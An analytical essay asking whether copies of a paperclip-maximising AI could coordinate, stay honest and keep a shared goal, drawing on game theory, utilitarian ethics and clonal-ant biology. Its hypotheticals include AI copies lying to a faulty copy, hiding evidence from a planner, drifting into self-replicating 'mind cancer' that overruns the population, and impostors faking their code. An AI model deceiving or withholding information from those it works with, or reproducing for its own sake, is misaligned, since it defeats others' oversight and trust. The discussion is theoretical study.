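Agents can still fail to coordinate when they record which tasks they have claimed. Cursor, which makes programming software, gave agents equal roles and a shared file where they could claim work and see what the others were doing. Although no agent had anything to gain by blocking the others, Cursor reports that this failed quickly because agents held on to their claims for too long or forgot to release them.

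A better shared record greatly helped one mathematical project. In 2026, dozens of copies of Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic reports that in early attempts the agents soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. These attempts contributed only about 7% of the substantive lines in the finished proof. The agents succeeded after switching to a platform that kept a map of all the theorems they needed and how those theorems depended on each other. They used it to decide what to prove next, and could search plain-language descriptions of earlier results to avoid proving them again. They finished in 11 days, and the final proof relies on 29,500 intermediate theorems that they proved.

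According to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), 1,000 agents running a newer model later did the same job in 30 hours, about nine times as fast. The team was more than ten times as large, if "dozens" means fewer than a hundred. The comparison does not isolate the effect of team size, because the model had also changed. But the result shows that a thousand copies of one model can coordinate well enough to complete a very large project.

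Mathematics may suit such teams unusually well, because a proof divides into exactly stated theorems that a computer can check separately. In other work with groups of agents, Anthropic found that coordination becomes much harder when the agents depend on one another, as in large software projects whose parts keep changing. Language models are also not paperclip maximisers. They forget things and misread instructions, so a more capable agent might avoid some of their failures. Even so, these projects ran into difficulties that the theory predicts, though the agents had no conflict of interest.

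### Conventions about roles

A paperclip civilisation would therefore need conventions. It would need a default for cases like Whiff and Poof's, such as "carry out the plan with the highest total unless too many copies are faulty". It would need serial numbers and a rule for using them, so that one copy repairs the furnace while another mines. Claims on tasks would have to expire, in case the copy holding one broke down. The copies would also need rules about who reports what to whom and whose decision stands when there is no time to compare evidence.

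Some of these conventions would resemble human norms. A copy that has claimed a repair should finish it or give notice, as a reliable colleague would. All the copies might follow one rule without exceptions, as citizens do under an impartial law. Emmons and colleagues observe that symmetrical treatment in civic life often comes from ideas of fairness and justice. They also compare programming robots before anyone knows the robots' roles to Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their place in society.

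But human rules also have to settle complaints about fairness, which don't arise among the copies. Suppose two flatmates need one person to clean the bathroom each week. The rule "the older one always does it" would coordinate them perfectly, but the older one would still object because she would rather the other did it. Taking turns would resolve her complaint. Among the copies, "the lower serial number always does it" leaves nobody worse off by its own standards. Swapping two copies' jobs would change nothing that either wants, unless one was better at the work, in which case both would want that one to do it.

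The same is true of lotteries. People often draw lots to give everyone an equal chance of avoiding an unpleasant job, and they would object to a loaded draw. The copies would draw lots only to avoid all doing the same thing. In the furnace example, they would choose odds of 80 to 20 over a fair coin because those odds give a higher total, and they would stop drawing lots once they had serial numbers.

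## Whether a shared goal makes honesty automatic

The copies' conventions about who does what are useful only if the copies can rely on each other's reports. A copy that runs a furnace, for example, has to know which mine has rich ore. The copy at the mine gains nothing by misleading it, but that may not be enough to make honesty automatic. In 1967, the philosopher D. H. Hodgson argued that perfectly rational agents who all shared one goal would have no reason to tell each other the truth, or to believe what they heard.

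### Hodgson's circle

In *Consequences of Utilitarianism*, Hodgson imagined a society of act-utilitarians who are fully rational, always act for the best and know this about each other. Like the copies, they have a single agent-neutral goal. MIT's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15* breaks his argument into small steps, which also work for two copies, a speaker and a hearer:

1. The speaker tells the truth only if doing so will lead to more paperclips than saying something else.
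2. A true report leads to more paperclips only if the hearer believes it and acts on it.
3. So the speaker has a reason to tell the truth only if it expects the hearer to believe it.
4. The hearer has a reason to believe the report only if it expects the speaker to tell the truth.
5. So, by step 3, the hearer has a reason to believe the report only if it thinks the speaker expects it to.
6. But the speaker has no grounds for expecting this until the hearer has a reason to believe, and the hearer has no such reason until the speaker has a reason to tell the truth.
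7. So the speaker has no reason to tell the truth, and the hearer has no reason to expect it.

Hodgson argued the same way about promises. A promise to do something makes it more worth doing only if the other person counts on it, and she will count on it only if the promise has made it more worth doing. He concluded that acting on the utilitarian principle would probably have worse consequences than acting on more specific moral rules, even if everyone applied the principle correctly.

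If Hodgson is right, copies of the paperclip maximiser could not tell one another where the ore was. They would hardly be cooperating on a large scale, so their civilisation would not be a counterexample. Someone who thinks that cooperation implies human values could add that people escape the circle because they care about honesty for its own sake.

Suppose a vein of ore is equally likely to lie north or south of a crossroads, and only a scout knows where it is. The scout radios "north" or "south" to a driver. If the driver goes the right way, the copies make 1,000 paperclips; otherwise they make none. If the scout picks its words at random and the driver ignores them, the copies average 500, which is Hodgson's stalemate. If the scout sends the right word and the driver believes it, they make 1,000 every time. Both patterns are equilibria, much as "both push" and "neither pushes" are for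 Regan's Whiff and Poof. A code in which "north" means south and "south" means north is also an equilibrium and also yields 1,000.

The stalemate is easy to break. If the driver thinks the scout has a 51% chance of sending the right word, following it yields 510 on average, compared with 500 for ignoring it. If the scout thinks the driver is even slightly more likely to follow its word than to do the opposite, it should send the right one.

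### Singer, Gibbard and Lewis

Peter Singer replied to Hodgson in 1972, pointing out that Hodgson had found no reason for anyone to lie, only the lack of a sufficient reason to tell the truth. An ideal utilitarian society would lack the usual motives for lying, such as self-interest, malice and pride. Singer also argued that a question has one true answer but many false ones, so a true answer is more likely than a false one to guide the hearer correctly, even if she has only a 50% chance of believing it. This works for a question such as when the next bus leaves, but MIT's handout objects that it fails when only two answers are possible, such as whether there is a late train on Mondays or whether the ore is north or south.

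Singer also replied that truth-telling is a useful practice, so utilitarians have a reason to help establish it. Hodgson had anticipated this. He thought that people could form a habit of telling the truth only by resolving not to ask each time whether the truth was best, which would mean partly giving up act-utilitarianism. According to the handout, one lie does little damage to a practice, so wanting to preserve it is a weak reason for telling the truth on any particular occasion.

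In his 1971 doctoral dissertation, Allan Gibbard considered two act-utilitarians who have agreed to play tennis. Each will go to the courts only if the other is likely enough to be there. Gibbard argued that if both know people in their society have kept such agreements, each has good reason to expect the other to turn up. He thought that in a society without this history, people would sometimes keep an agreement in order to teach others what to expect.

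In David Lewis's example, two act-utilitarians in separate rooms must each press a red or a green button, and they do the most good only if they press the same colour. They can do this if one tells the other which button he has pressed and the other believes him. Lewis supposed that both would be truthful whenever it was best for the other to have true beliefs. Hodgson objected that they have no right to assume this. According to the abstract of his 1972 paper on PhilArchive, Lewis replied that Hodgson had tacitly allowed his utilitarians only the premises he wrote into the example. Nothing in utilitarianism prevents people from knowing more than that about each other.

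### Piper's rejoinder

The philosopher Adrian Piper defended Hodgson in *Utility, Publicity and Manipulation* (1978). She argued that Singer was wrong to think the motives for lying would disappear, because benevolence is itself a motive to lie. A utilitarian will deceive people whenever this is better for everyone. She also thought Singer's examples were persuasive only because people already expect the truth and plan around it, which is what he needed to explain.

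Piper similarly objected to Gibbard and Lewis that a history of kept agreements presupposes that people could make and keep the first one. She also denied that Hodgson's utilitarians face a choice between just two options. Two people who have "agreed" to play tennis, but whose words give each other no information, might go to the courts, stay at home, walk the dog or do a headstand. She also thought that one kept promise would teach nobody anything, because any good results would have come about without anyone relying on the promise, and so would give no reason to rely on the next.

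In her later book, *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper considered a suggestion she credits to John Rawls, that people might keep the habit of truth-telling they had before they all became utilitarians. She replied, in the chapter *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider*, that the old habit had good consequences because most people were not utilitarians and followed it anyway. Once everyone knows that everyone will follow a rule only on occasions when doing so is best, she argued, they have to suspend their old expectations.

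Piper is right that the shared goal does not by itself produce honesty. The scout and driver could both want nothing but paperclips and still be stuck at 500. But it does not follow that truth-telling is impossible. She states Hodgson's two premises as "if an act has greater utility, then it is expected" and "if it is expected, then it has greater utility". Both premises are true in a society where everyone tells the truth and expects it, and in one where nobody does either, so some further fact has to determine which society will exist. Lewis's reply holds because it requires only that there be such a fact, and Gibbard's holds because it supplies one. Singer's claim about true and false answers does not hold in general.

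The same point counts against Piper's answer to Rawls. If everyone has been telling the truth and believing one another, telling the truth is usually the best thing to do on each occasion, and discovering that the others are utilitarians gives nobody a reason to be the first to stop. Regan found a related gap in Hodgson's argument that utilitarians could not deter crime by punishing it. Hodgson had tacitly assumed that nothing the punisher did could change what offenders expected. Regan also thought that coordination among utilitarians was the easiest of the problems Hodgson raised, because they share a goal, and that winning the trust of people with different principles was harder.

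The copies have the further fact they need, which is a shared practice of treating records as true. They all descend from one maximiser, which must have kept records, and a record is useful only if its later reader trusts its writer. If Hodgson's argument showed that honest communication was impossible, it would also show that a solitary utilitarian could not keep a diary. Each copy inherits the original's notation and its practice of trusting its records, and knows that the others have inherited them too. The number of possible codes, like Piper's endless list of things to do instead of playing tennis, would matter only if the copies had to find a code by chance.

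### How closely interests must agree

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender and a receiver who want different actions. It is the standard economic account of cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send and that the receiver cannot check.

In the usual worked example, a state θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the sender observes it. The receiver hears a message and chooses an action *a*. The receiver's loss is (*a* − θ)², so it wants *a* to equal θ. The sender's loss is (*a* − θ − *b*)², so it wants *a* to exceed θ by *b*. For example, θ could be the richness of a mine, and *a* the share of a fleet of lorries that a depot sends there. A copy that cared only about its own mine's output would want more lorries than the depot wanted to send.

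When *b* is above zero, the sender cannot credibly report θ exactly, because it would have a reason to exaggerate if the receiver believed exact figures. But it may be able to say truthfully which of several ranges θ falls in, and the receiver will then choose the middle of that range. For this to be stable, a sender whose θ lies on the boundary between two ranges must find the two resulting actions equally good. *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024) shows that this makes each range 4*b* longer than the one below it. If there are *N* ranges and the lowest has length *L*, their lengths add up to *NL* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. *L* can be positive only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below 1, so the greatest possible number of distinct messages is the largest whole number *N* that meets this condition.

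If *b* is 0.25, two messages would make the expression exactly 1, which is too high. The sender can therefore use only one message, and always sending the same message conveys nothing.

If *b* is 0.1, two messages give 0.4 and three give 1.2, so two is the maximum. The lower range has length (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3. The receiver chooses 0.15 on hearing "low" and 0.65 on hearing "high". A sender that observes exactly 0.3 prefers an action of 0.4, which is 0.25 from each of the receiver's two choices.

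| Gap *b* | Most messages possible | Receiver's average loss with that many |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0 | no limit | 0 |

The sender can disclose everything only when *b* is 0, as it is for copies with an agent-neutral goal and the same beliefs. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, gives a bomb disposal squad as an obvious example of people who can communicate because their interests coincide. But he notes that even then the theory can never rule out "babbling", an equilibrium in which the sender's words are random and the receiver ignores them. As in the crossroads example, a common interest makes honest communication possible but does not guarantee it.

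Later work suggests how agents might get past babbling. Wolitzky describes a result by Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008) for senders with a small bias. Suppose there is a tiny chance that the sender will simply report the truth and a tiny chance that the receiver will simply believe the message. If higher messages also go with higher states and higher actions, only the most informative equilibrium remains in the worked example. Singer had sometimes suggested that utilitarians would be at least slightly more likely to tell the truth than to lie. The question in the handout is why anyone should think so. For the copies, their inherited notation is a good reason to expect this.

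Honest messages do not require identical goals either. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two products and wants only to sell one of them. Because the seller doesn't care which one the buyer chooses, she believes the seller about which is better. This information raises the chance of a sale from 50% to two-thirds, so the seller has a reason to tell the truth that doesn't depend on integrity.

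### Signals between relatives

Biologists face a similar problem with animals that beg. A chick that begs harder may get more food, so every chick has a reason to exaggerate, and if they all do, their parents have a reason to ignore them. John Maynard Smith modelled such cases with the Sir Philip Sidney game, named after an Elizabethan soldier who is said to have given his water to another man while dying of his wounds.

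Suppose one animal has water that a relative may need. Giving it away lowers the owner's chance of survival by 20 percentage points. Without the water, a desperate relative will certainly die, while a merely thirsty one's chance of survival falls by 8 points. The relative can ask for the water with a signal that lowers its own chance of survival by *c* points. Natural selection favours an animal that values its relative's survival at a fraction *r* of its own, where *r* measures how closely related they are.

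A merely thirsty animal that asks for water gains 8 points but loses *c* by signalling and 20*r* through the harm to its relative, so it will stay quiet if *c* is above 8 − 20*r*. Between half-siblings, for whom *r* is ¼, honesty requires *c* to be above 3. Between full siblings, for whom *r* is ½, the threshold is −2, so signals are honest even if *c* is 0. A thirsty clone, for whom *r* is 1, would lose 12 points by asking falsely, even if *c* were 0. In both sibling cases, a desperate animal still gains by asking, and the owner does better by giving the water if the animal asks and keeping it otherwise.

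The copies resemble the clones, since each counts paperclips made by another copy exactly as it counts its own. They would not need costly signals to keep one another honest, as long as no impostor could pass as a copy. But the game assumes that both animals agree about how much good the water would do. If they disagreed, close kinship would not be enough to keep them honest.

### Withholding evidence from a copy that disagrees

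Agents can want the same thing and still disagree about how to get it. The economists Yeon-Koo Che and Navin Kartik studied this in 2009, in *Opinions as Incentives*. In their model, an adviser and a decision-maker have the same preferences but start with different opinions about the facts. The adviser may discover evidence, which it can show or conceal but not fake. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts models of this type, in which agents cannot lie, with cheap talk, in which they can lie freely.

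Suppose one copy, the planner, must decide how many furnaces to build on a new planet. The planner thinks the best number is 40, based on experience elsewhere, and another copy, the prospector, thinks it is 60. The prospector may obtain a survey reading, which each copy would average with its own estimate. If the reading is 30, the prospector lowers its estimate to 45. The planner would lower its own to 35 if it saw the reading, but will build 40 if it hears nothing. The prospector thinks 40 is the better choice, so it says nothing. If the planner takes silence to mean that the prospector has no reading, the prospector will conceal every reading between 0 and 40.

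Neither copy is selfish, and the prospector withholds the reading because it wants more paperclips. This is Piper's benevolent deceiver again, an exception to the claim that agents that share a goal will be open with each other. A lasting difference of opinion has much the same effect as the gap *b*, because after any reading the prospector still wants 10 more furnaces than the planner does.

A planner that knew the prospector hid low readings would be suspicious of silence. If it knew there was a reading, it would infer that the number was low and cut its plan below 40, so concealment would gain less. It would then infer that only still lower readings were worth hiding and cut its plan again, until concealment gained nothing. Concealment can still work only because the planner can't be sure there is a reading. When there is none, the planner's suspicion leads it to build fewer furnaces for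 no good reason.

Che and Kartik also found that an adviser who disagrees with the decision-maker has more reason to look for evidence, since he expects it to move the decision-maker towards his view. The prospector expects a reading of 60, which would move the planner to 50. Che and Kartik concluded that a decision-maker who can choose among many advisers should pick one with a somewhat different opinion, even though he might conceal things.

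Whether the copies would withhold evidence depends on where their disagreement comes from. If they began with the same assumptions and differ only in what they have seen, the planner's estimate of 40 gives the prospector new evidence. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start with the same probabilities and their estimates are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be equal. Copies that interpret evidence in the same way can also exchange all their records, which removes the disagreement and with it any reason to hide evidence.

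Copies that share all their data may still disagree if experience has changed how they interpret it. A copy that has spent a century on volcanic planets may have reduced millions of surveys to a general expectation of rich ore, then deleted the surveys to save space. It can report the expectation but not the evidence behind it, so if another copy discounts the report, the two will disagree even after exchanging every record they still have. More shared evidence would narrow the gap, because the original opinions count for less with each new reading. If every reading counts as much as an opinion, the planner and prospector will differ by 20/(*n* + 1) furnaces after *n* shared readings, which is 10 after one reading, 2 after nine and 0.2 after ninety-nine. But the copies must share the early readings first, when they have the strongest motive to conceal them.

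The copies could deal with this by having every survey instrument broadcast its readings automatically. They could also preserve the original program's way of weighing evidence and use it for joint decisions. These measures would resemble a human institution's rules against concealment, such as a requirement that researchers publish disappointing results. The human rules guard partly against people who want money or fame, whereas the copies' rules would guard only against misplaced confidence.

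### A convention or a virtue

The copies could be honest in a precise sense drawn from Lewis's wider theory of language. Speaks (2008), in *Lewis on conventions and meaning*, explains that for Lewis the meanings of words rest on conventions of truthfulness and trust. People who share a language ordinarily say a sentence only if they believe what it means, and ordinarily believe it when they hear it. Each expects this of the others, which gives each a good reason to keep doing it. The copies' notation fits this description, so they could all be truthful and trusting in this sense without any of them caring about honesty.

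The copies' honesty would differ from what people usually praise as honesty. In *Truthfulness without Truth*, Hazlett takes up the philosopher Bernard Williams's "virtues of truth", which include sincerity and accuracy. The copies would work hard at accuracy, because mistakes waste metal. On sincerity, however, Hazlett argues that lying is bad in something like the way a false promise is bad, not because false belief is bad. A copy would object to a lie only if the resulting false belief led to fewer paperclips.

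An honest person also tells the truth when doing so harms her own interests. For example, an engineer might carelessly wreck a furnace and report it, knowing that she may lose her job. A copy that wrecked a furnace would send the same report, but it would have no temptation to hide the accident, because concealing it could only delay the repair. In the cheap-talk model, the engineer's kind of honesty is like a penalty for lying that the sender bears even if nobody finds out. It is most useful when *b* is above zero and the sender would otherwise exaggerate.

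*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses the same idea to test language models whose preferences differ from those of the people they advise. The formula gives the maximum number of distinct messages a purely strategic adviser could use in equilibrium, so a model that conveys substantially more of them is revealing more than strategy can explain. The test could not detect such honesty in the copies, because when *b* is 0 even a purely strategic adviser can reveal everything.

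A shared goal also affects promises. In the abstract on PhilArchive, J. L. Mackie argues that utilitarians could manage something close to truth-telling but would make little use of promises, because promises normally help people with different purposes to compromise. Singer thought a utilitarian's promise would be a prediction, "I will do this unless it turns out to be for the worse." According to the handout, this is less useful than a real promise because the other person can't rely on it as much. But one copy of the paperclip maximiser would want another to break its word whenever that led to more paperclips, even after counting the disruption to everyone's plans.

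A defender of the claim that cooperation implies human values might reply that the copies would do better with a fixed disposition to tell the truth. They have limited computing power, and a copy that weighed every possible lie would sometimes miscalculate. The handout makes a similar point about utilitarians who love their children. Their love sometimes leads them to do less good than they could, but they would do less good overall without it. If the copies gave themselves a strong aversion to lying, they would sometimes tell the truth even when a lie looked better, which is close to what an honest person does.

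An aversion to lying is probably the closest the copies could come to having honesty as a virtue. But they would keep it only while it led to more paperclips, and they would make exceptions wherever lying produced more. Suppose a fault makes one copy shut down its factory for a month whenever it hears of a leak, however small. If the others could not repair the fault, they would tell the copy there was no leak and fix the pipe themselves. Some people would do the same with an anxious colleague, but an honest person would feel at least some reluctance.

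## Whether copies go on sharing one goal

The argument that the civilisation can do without human values assumes that copying an agent always produces another agent with the same goal, and that the goal stays the same however many times the copies copy themselves. Both assumptions can be false. A faulty copy that panics at every leak still wants paperclips, but a copy that wanted staples would be far more dangerous, because the others would believe its reports and send it their coal.

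### Identical programs with rival goals

Suppose the first maximiser's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible itself. This goal is agent-relative, so each copy would want the wire for itself and the copies would be rivals. If the goal were instead for machine number 1 to make as many paperclips as possible, it would be agent-neutral, and every copy would want machine number 1 to have the wire.

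While a maximiser is the only one making paperclips, it behaves the same way whether it wants paperclips to exist or wants to be the one that makes them. Watching it alone therefore can't show which goal it has. Designers might test one such agent thoroughly, run a million copies, and then find that the copies are rivals because each wants to make the paperclips itself.

A maximiser with the agent-relative goal would foresee that an exact copy would compete with it for metal. It would do better to build helpers that wanted machine number 1 to make the paperclips. A large population of rival copies is therefore more likely to result from a designer's mistake than from a maximiser's own plans.

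Rival copies might cooperate for a while. Two copies with the same information would choose alike in the paperclip version of the prisoner's dilemma. Some philosophers would therefore say that each should send its surplus, because the other will then do the same. But a factory with spare steel and a factory with spare coal already have different information, and the copies' experiences would diverge further every day. Once they could no longer count on choosing alike, they would need fines, contracts or reputations to keep cooperating, as human traders do.

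Arguments about human clones usually depend on the same distinction. Suppose a man wakes up beside a perfect duplicate. Both remember marrying the same woman and buying the same house, and each wants to go home to her. Only the original has a legal claim to the marriage and the house, so the duplicate has a reason to take his place. The original can work this out, and the duplicate knows it, so each may decide to strike first. They are enemies because each wants the life for himself. They could make peace by announcing the duplication and sharing the man's legal rights, or by tossing a coin to decide who goes home and who starts a new life. These solutions rely on rights and fair procedures, which copies with an agent-neutral goal do not need.

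People may also be wrong about what their duplicates would agree to. Someone who expects a duplicate to die gladly for a good cause may be imagining an idealised version of himself. In the fantasy novel *Mother of Learning*, a mage makes temporary duplicates with his own mind, and they feel differently about being dismissed once they face it themselves.

Human clones would start with different minds. In *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, the essayist Gwern Branwen complains that science fiction treats clones like AIs copied in a computer, when they would be identical twins born at different times. He assumes that genes account for about half of the differences between people, and a shared upbringing for perhaps another fifth. Clones would therefore have similar intelligence and personalities but would often disagree about politics and religion.

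Gwern still expects clans of clones to be deeply loyal, with private languages and strict codes of honour. A clan would learn its members' typical illnesses and weaknesses, and design its schools and even its cooking around them. Members who left would lose these benefits, which he thinks would strongly deter them from defecting. As an example of how cloning could go wrong, he cites a fictional woman, Doris Finch, whose duplicates betray one another. His clans are speculative, but they illustrate why clones might need loyalty and honour, since their goals only partly overlap even though they share genes.

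### How fast goals could drift

Even if the first maximiser's goal is agent-neutral, copying may change it. If each copying alters the goal with probability *u*, the chance that a lineage's goal is unchanged after *n* copyings is (1 − *u*)ⁿ. When *u* is 0.1%, about 37% of lineages have an unchanged goal after 1,000 copyings.

The chance that a copy keeps the original's goal depends on how many copyings separate it from the original, not on how many copies exist. Thirty rounds of doubling turn one maximiser into more than a billion, so a civilisation of that size could keep every copy within 30 copyings of the original. If each copying has a 0.1% chance of altering the goal, 97% of lineages would be unchanged after 30 copyings. If every copy came directly from the original, 99.9% would be unchanged, although a billion copies would still include about a million with altered goals.

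Many altered copies would do limited harm. Copies that came to want staples, for example, would waste some metal until the others noticed. An alteration that made copies multiply faster would be much worse. Suppose one copy in a million comes to want more copies of itself instead of more paperclips, and its lineage multiplies 1% faster per generation than the rest. The ratio of altered to unaltered copies grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation, so after t generations it has grown by a factor of 1.01ᵗ. The two groups are equal in number when that factor reaches a million, which takes about 1,400 generations. After roughly 460 more, 99% of the population is altered. With a 10% advantage, the altered copies would equal the rest in number after about 145 generations.

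Such an advantage is plausible. A paperclip maximiser builds another copy only when that is the best use of the metal, and it eventually has to stop expanding and make paperclips. A copy that wants more of its own kind can put everything into expansion. If a generation lasts a year, the other copies have about 14 centuries to notice the change before the altered ones become as numerous as they are, but if it lasts a minute, they have less than a day.

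A little policing could prevent the takeover. If the unaltered copies found and repaired just 1% of the altered ones in each generation, they would cancel the 1% advantage, because 1.01 × 0.99 is slightly less than 1. But they would have to do this everywhere, including in places they could not easily inspect.

### Distance and "mind cancer"

Millidge argues that distance limits the spread of a single set of values. He imagines a mind that fills a Dyson sphere, a structure built around a star to collect its energy. Signals would take minutes to cross this mind but years to reach Alpha Centauri, so it could not run a colony there as part of itself. It would have to send successors and hope their values stayed aligned with its own. A probe billions of light years away would exchange only a few thoughts with home over billions of years, and would otherwise act alone.

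Millidge expects that a mind would not send a probe if it thought the probe's values would diverge too far. How fast values diverge, and how well the mind can prevent it, would therefore determine how large a realm with coherent values could become.

A simple calculation supports his concern. Suppose a colony at Alpha Centauri replaces its copies once a day. An altered lineage with a 1% advantage could grow from one in a million to half the colony in under four years. A warning sent on the first day would take more than four years to arrive.

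A paperclip maximiser would include this risk in its calculations. Suppose a loyal colony would add 100 trillion paperclips to the total, while a disloyal one would reduce it by 1,000 trillion by competing for metal. The colony is worth founding only if the chance of disloyalty is below 1 in 11. The civilisation might therefore stop expanding while plenty of metal was still within reach, because it could not trust its descendants.

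Millidge uses the term "mind cancer" for the possibility that some members of a mind made of many minds start reproducing for their own sake. He compares the techniques that keep the members aligned to the body's defences against cancer. He offers this as speculation and says he has not developed it in much depth. But the lineage that multiplies 1% faster is an example of mind cancer, and shows that even a small and initially rare change could be fatal.

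### Checking a copy

One could reply that digital copies don't have to drift the way living things do, because a machine can compare its program with a stored master copy, bit by bit, and replace anything that differs. It can check for differences with less work by comparing fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from a file so that almost any change to the file changes the code.

Storing three versions of the goal in each copy would also help. Suppose each version has a 0.1% chance of changing, independently of the others, whenever a new copy is made, and the new copy then corrects all three to match the majority. The correction can fail only if at least two versions change at once, which has a chance of about 3 in a million. After 1,000 copyings, at least 99.7% of lineages would still have the original goal, compared with 37% without the correction. As Carl Shulman pointed out about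 superorganisms, values take up little storage, so the copies could store far more than three versions.

These methods work for an explicit goal stored in a separate file. An AI that learns its goal might have no such file, and comparing the whole AI with the master copy would flag everything useful it had learned since. Even an explicit goal needs interpretation. A copy that has spent centuries designing smaller and smaller paperclips might come to count a bent wire a few atoms wide as a paperclip, though it could never hold paper. Its goal file would still match the master copy. To detect this change, the copies would have to test one another's judgement on difficult cases and have a way to settle whose was right. The original program's judgement is the natural standard, but that program might never have considered anything so small.

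### Impostors

A maximiser that is building a machine can run the new program in a test environment and inspect every part before releasing the machine. A machine that arrives from elsewhere is harder to check. It can send its source code, but a staple maximiser could send the paperclip maximiser's code while running its own. On one pessimistic view, the more advanced two agents are, the harder it is for them to prove their values to each other, and even two instances of the same code can cheat each other.

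A digital signature would not solve the problem. It could show that a message came from a machine holding a secret key that only copies receive, but a copy whose goal had changed would still have the key, and an impostor might have stolen it.

Another proposal is for the two agents to build a third together, with each watching every step. They would give it a goal they both accept, then hand over all their resources to it. Neither would have to trust the other's claims about its code, because both would have seen the new agent's code. If both are true copies, the new agent's goal would be to make paperclips. But each must also be sure that the other has handed over everything, since a staple maximiser might keep a hidden factory.

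Paperclip maximisers could erase every newcomer's program and install a fresh copy of their own on its hardware, a procedure that would appal most human travellers. A true copy would accept this if the gain in security was worth more paperclips than the experience it would lose. An impostor that cared about its own survival would refuse. A fleet of staple maximisers might sacrifice one machine to learn how the procedure worked, but the civilisation would gain that machine. The copies could save a newcomer's records before erasing its program, but they would then have to decide whether to trust those records.

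In nature, members of a clone rely on cruder tests. The clonal raider ant has no queens. All its workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into daughters genetically almost identical to their mothers. Kronauer, Tsuji and colleagues (2013), in *Non–nest mate discrimination and clonal colony structure in the parthenogenetic ant*, examined the DNA of 225 workers from 22 colonies in Okinawa. Each colony contained only one clonal lineage, and average relatedness within colonies was 0.99, where 1 means identical. But in 13 of the colonies, the clones had developed small genetic differences.

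The researchers then put marked ants into other colonies and counted hostile responses, such as biting and attempts to sting. Residents were significantly more hostile to outsiders than to their own nestmates in eight of nine pairings between different lineages, but in only two of ten within the same lineage. The ants were much better at recognising outsiders from a different lineage than near-copies from another nest. The paperclip copies might also have difficulty recognising an altered copy, since it would resemble them more closely than any outsider would.

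### Ants that police their own clone

Clonal ants are the nearest natural equivalent to a society of copies, although sharing genes is not the same as sharing a goal. Ants have behaviours that tended to spread their genes in the past, but they do not set out to spread them. Still, if policing exists only to settle conflicts between genetically different individuals, true clones should not police one another.

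Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, give two explanations of why workers in many species stop one another from laying eggs. Workers may do this because they are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, or because uncontrolled egg-laying would make the colony less efficient. Hammond and Keller compared 50 species of ants, bees and wasps, and a summary of their work, *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004), reports that workers police one another to increase efficiency and not purely because of relatedness. Clonal colonies offer a more direct test, because differences in relatedness cannot explain policing in them. Kellner (2009), in *When and where to have sex?*, explains that an ant in a true clone colony has practically the same genetic success whether she or a nestmate reproduces.

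Hartmann, Wantia and colleagues (2003), in *Worker policing without genetic conflicts in a clonal ant*, nevertheless found policing in *Platythyrea punctata*, a species in which one worker usually lays all the colony's eggs. According to Brunner's *Regulation of worker reproduction in ants* (2010), they split colonies in two, and a new egg-layer emerged in the half without one. After they reunited the halves, workers attacked the new egg-layers. Adding brood to a colony did not increase the number of young it raised, which suggests that a colony can rear the offspring of only one egg-layer. Hartmann and colleagues concluded that policing can make the group more efficient.

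A later experiment, reported in *Policing and dominance behaviour in the parthenogenetic ant Platythyrea punctata* (Brunner, Kellner and Heinze, 2009), complicates this picture. The researchers split and reunited six colonies of 45 to 59 ants. Genetic tests had found no variation within any colony. Once the fighting had died down, the researchers removed both egg-layers. The ants that had policed most actively now had active ovaries. New eggs appeared within two or three days, so these ants had probably begun preparing to lay while they were still attacking others for doing so.

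A clone has nothing to gain genetically by replacing another clone, although the same behaviour would look like hypocrisy in a human society. Brunner and colleagues suggest that fighting may benefit the whole colony by identifying the most fertile ant as the next egg-layer, or that the aggression may persist because occasional sex or the adoption of outsiders brings different genes into a colony. Later research makes the second explanation more credible. Colonies of this species often merge and so contain several genotypes, and policing is more intense where genetic diversity is greater.

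### Executions among raider ants

The clonal raider ant provides better evidence of policing without genetic conflict. Its colonies alternate between an 18-day phase in which workers lay eggs and a 16-day phase in which they raid other ants' nests to feed the larvae. For *Enforcement of Reproductive Synchrony via Policing in a Clonal Ant* (2013), Teseo, Kronauer and colleagues monitored 11 colonies for 13 months. They saw workers drag nestmates out of the nest, pin them down with their legs spread, and often kill them by biting and stinging over hours or days.

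Of 201 dissected victims, 92.5% had four to six ovarioles, the tubes in which eggs develop. Only about 5% of the ants in a normal colony have that many. Of 198 attackers, 93.4% had just two. About 85% of the 167 attacks with known timing took place in the raiding phase, when workers normally do not reproduce.

Larvae normally stop the workers from reproducing. In experimental colonies, the ants' ovaries developed only when there were no larvae. The victims' ovaries were as developed as those of ordinary egg-layers even though larvae were present, so the victims had apparently failed to respond to the larvae. In eight colonies, victims, attackers and ants that were not attacked were genetically identical at every marker tested. Two more colonies contained two genotypes that differed at a single point, but neither was more common among the victims.

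Teseo and colleagues concluded that the killings protect the colony's cycle. They estimated that between 0.09% and 0.9% of all ants are attacked, which is too many for mutation to be the likely cause, and suggested that the victims differ in how their genes are regulated. They compared the attackers to an immune system that finds and kills cancer cells. They also allowed that policing might have begun in a sexually reproducing ancestor whose colonies had genetic conflicts. That possibility matters for Richard Alexander's claim that morality arises from conflicts of interest, because policing in a clone could be left over from such conflicts. However, explaining why it persists would still require a present benefit.

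A follow-up study, *Dysfunctional reproductive physiology, and not reproductive activation, triggers policing in experimental colonies* (2013), tested whether active ovaries alone provoke an attack. Researchers put fertile ants into colonies in the raiding phase, and the residents never attacked them. The victims in the original study had an unusual mixture of chemicals on their bodies, which may be how the workers recognised them. The workers therefore seem to attack ants that cannot respond properly to the colony's signals, rather than every ant that is fertile at the wrong time.

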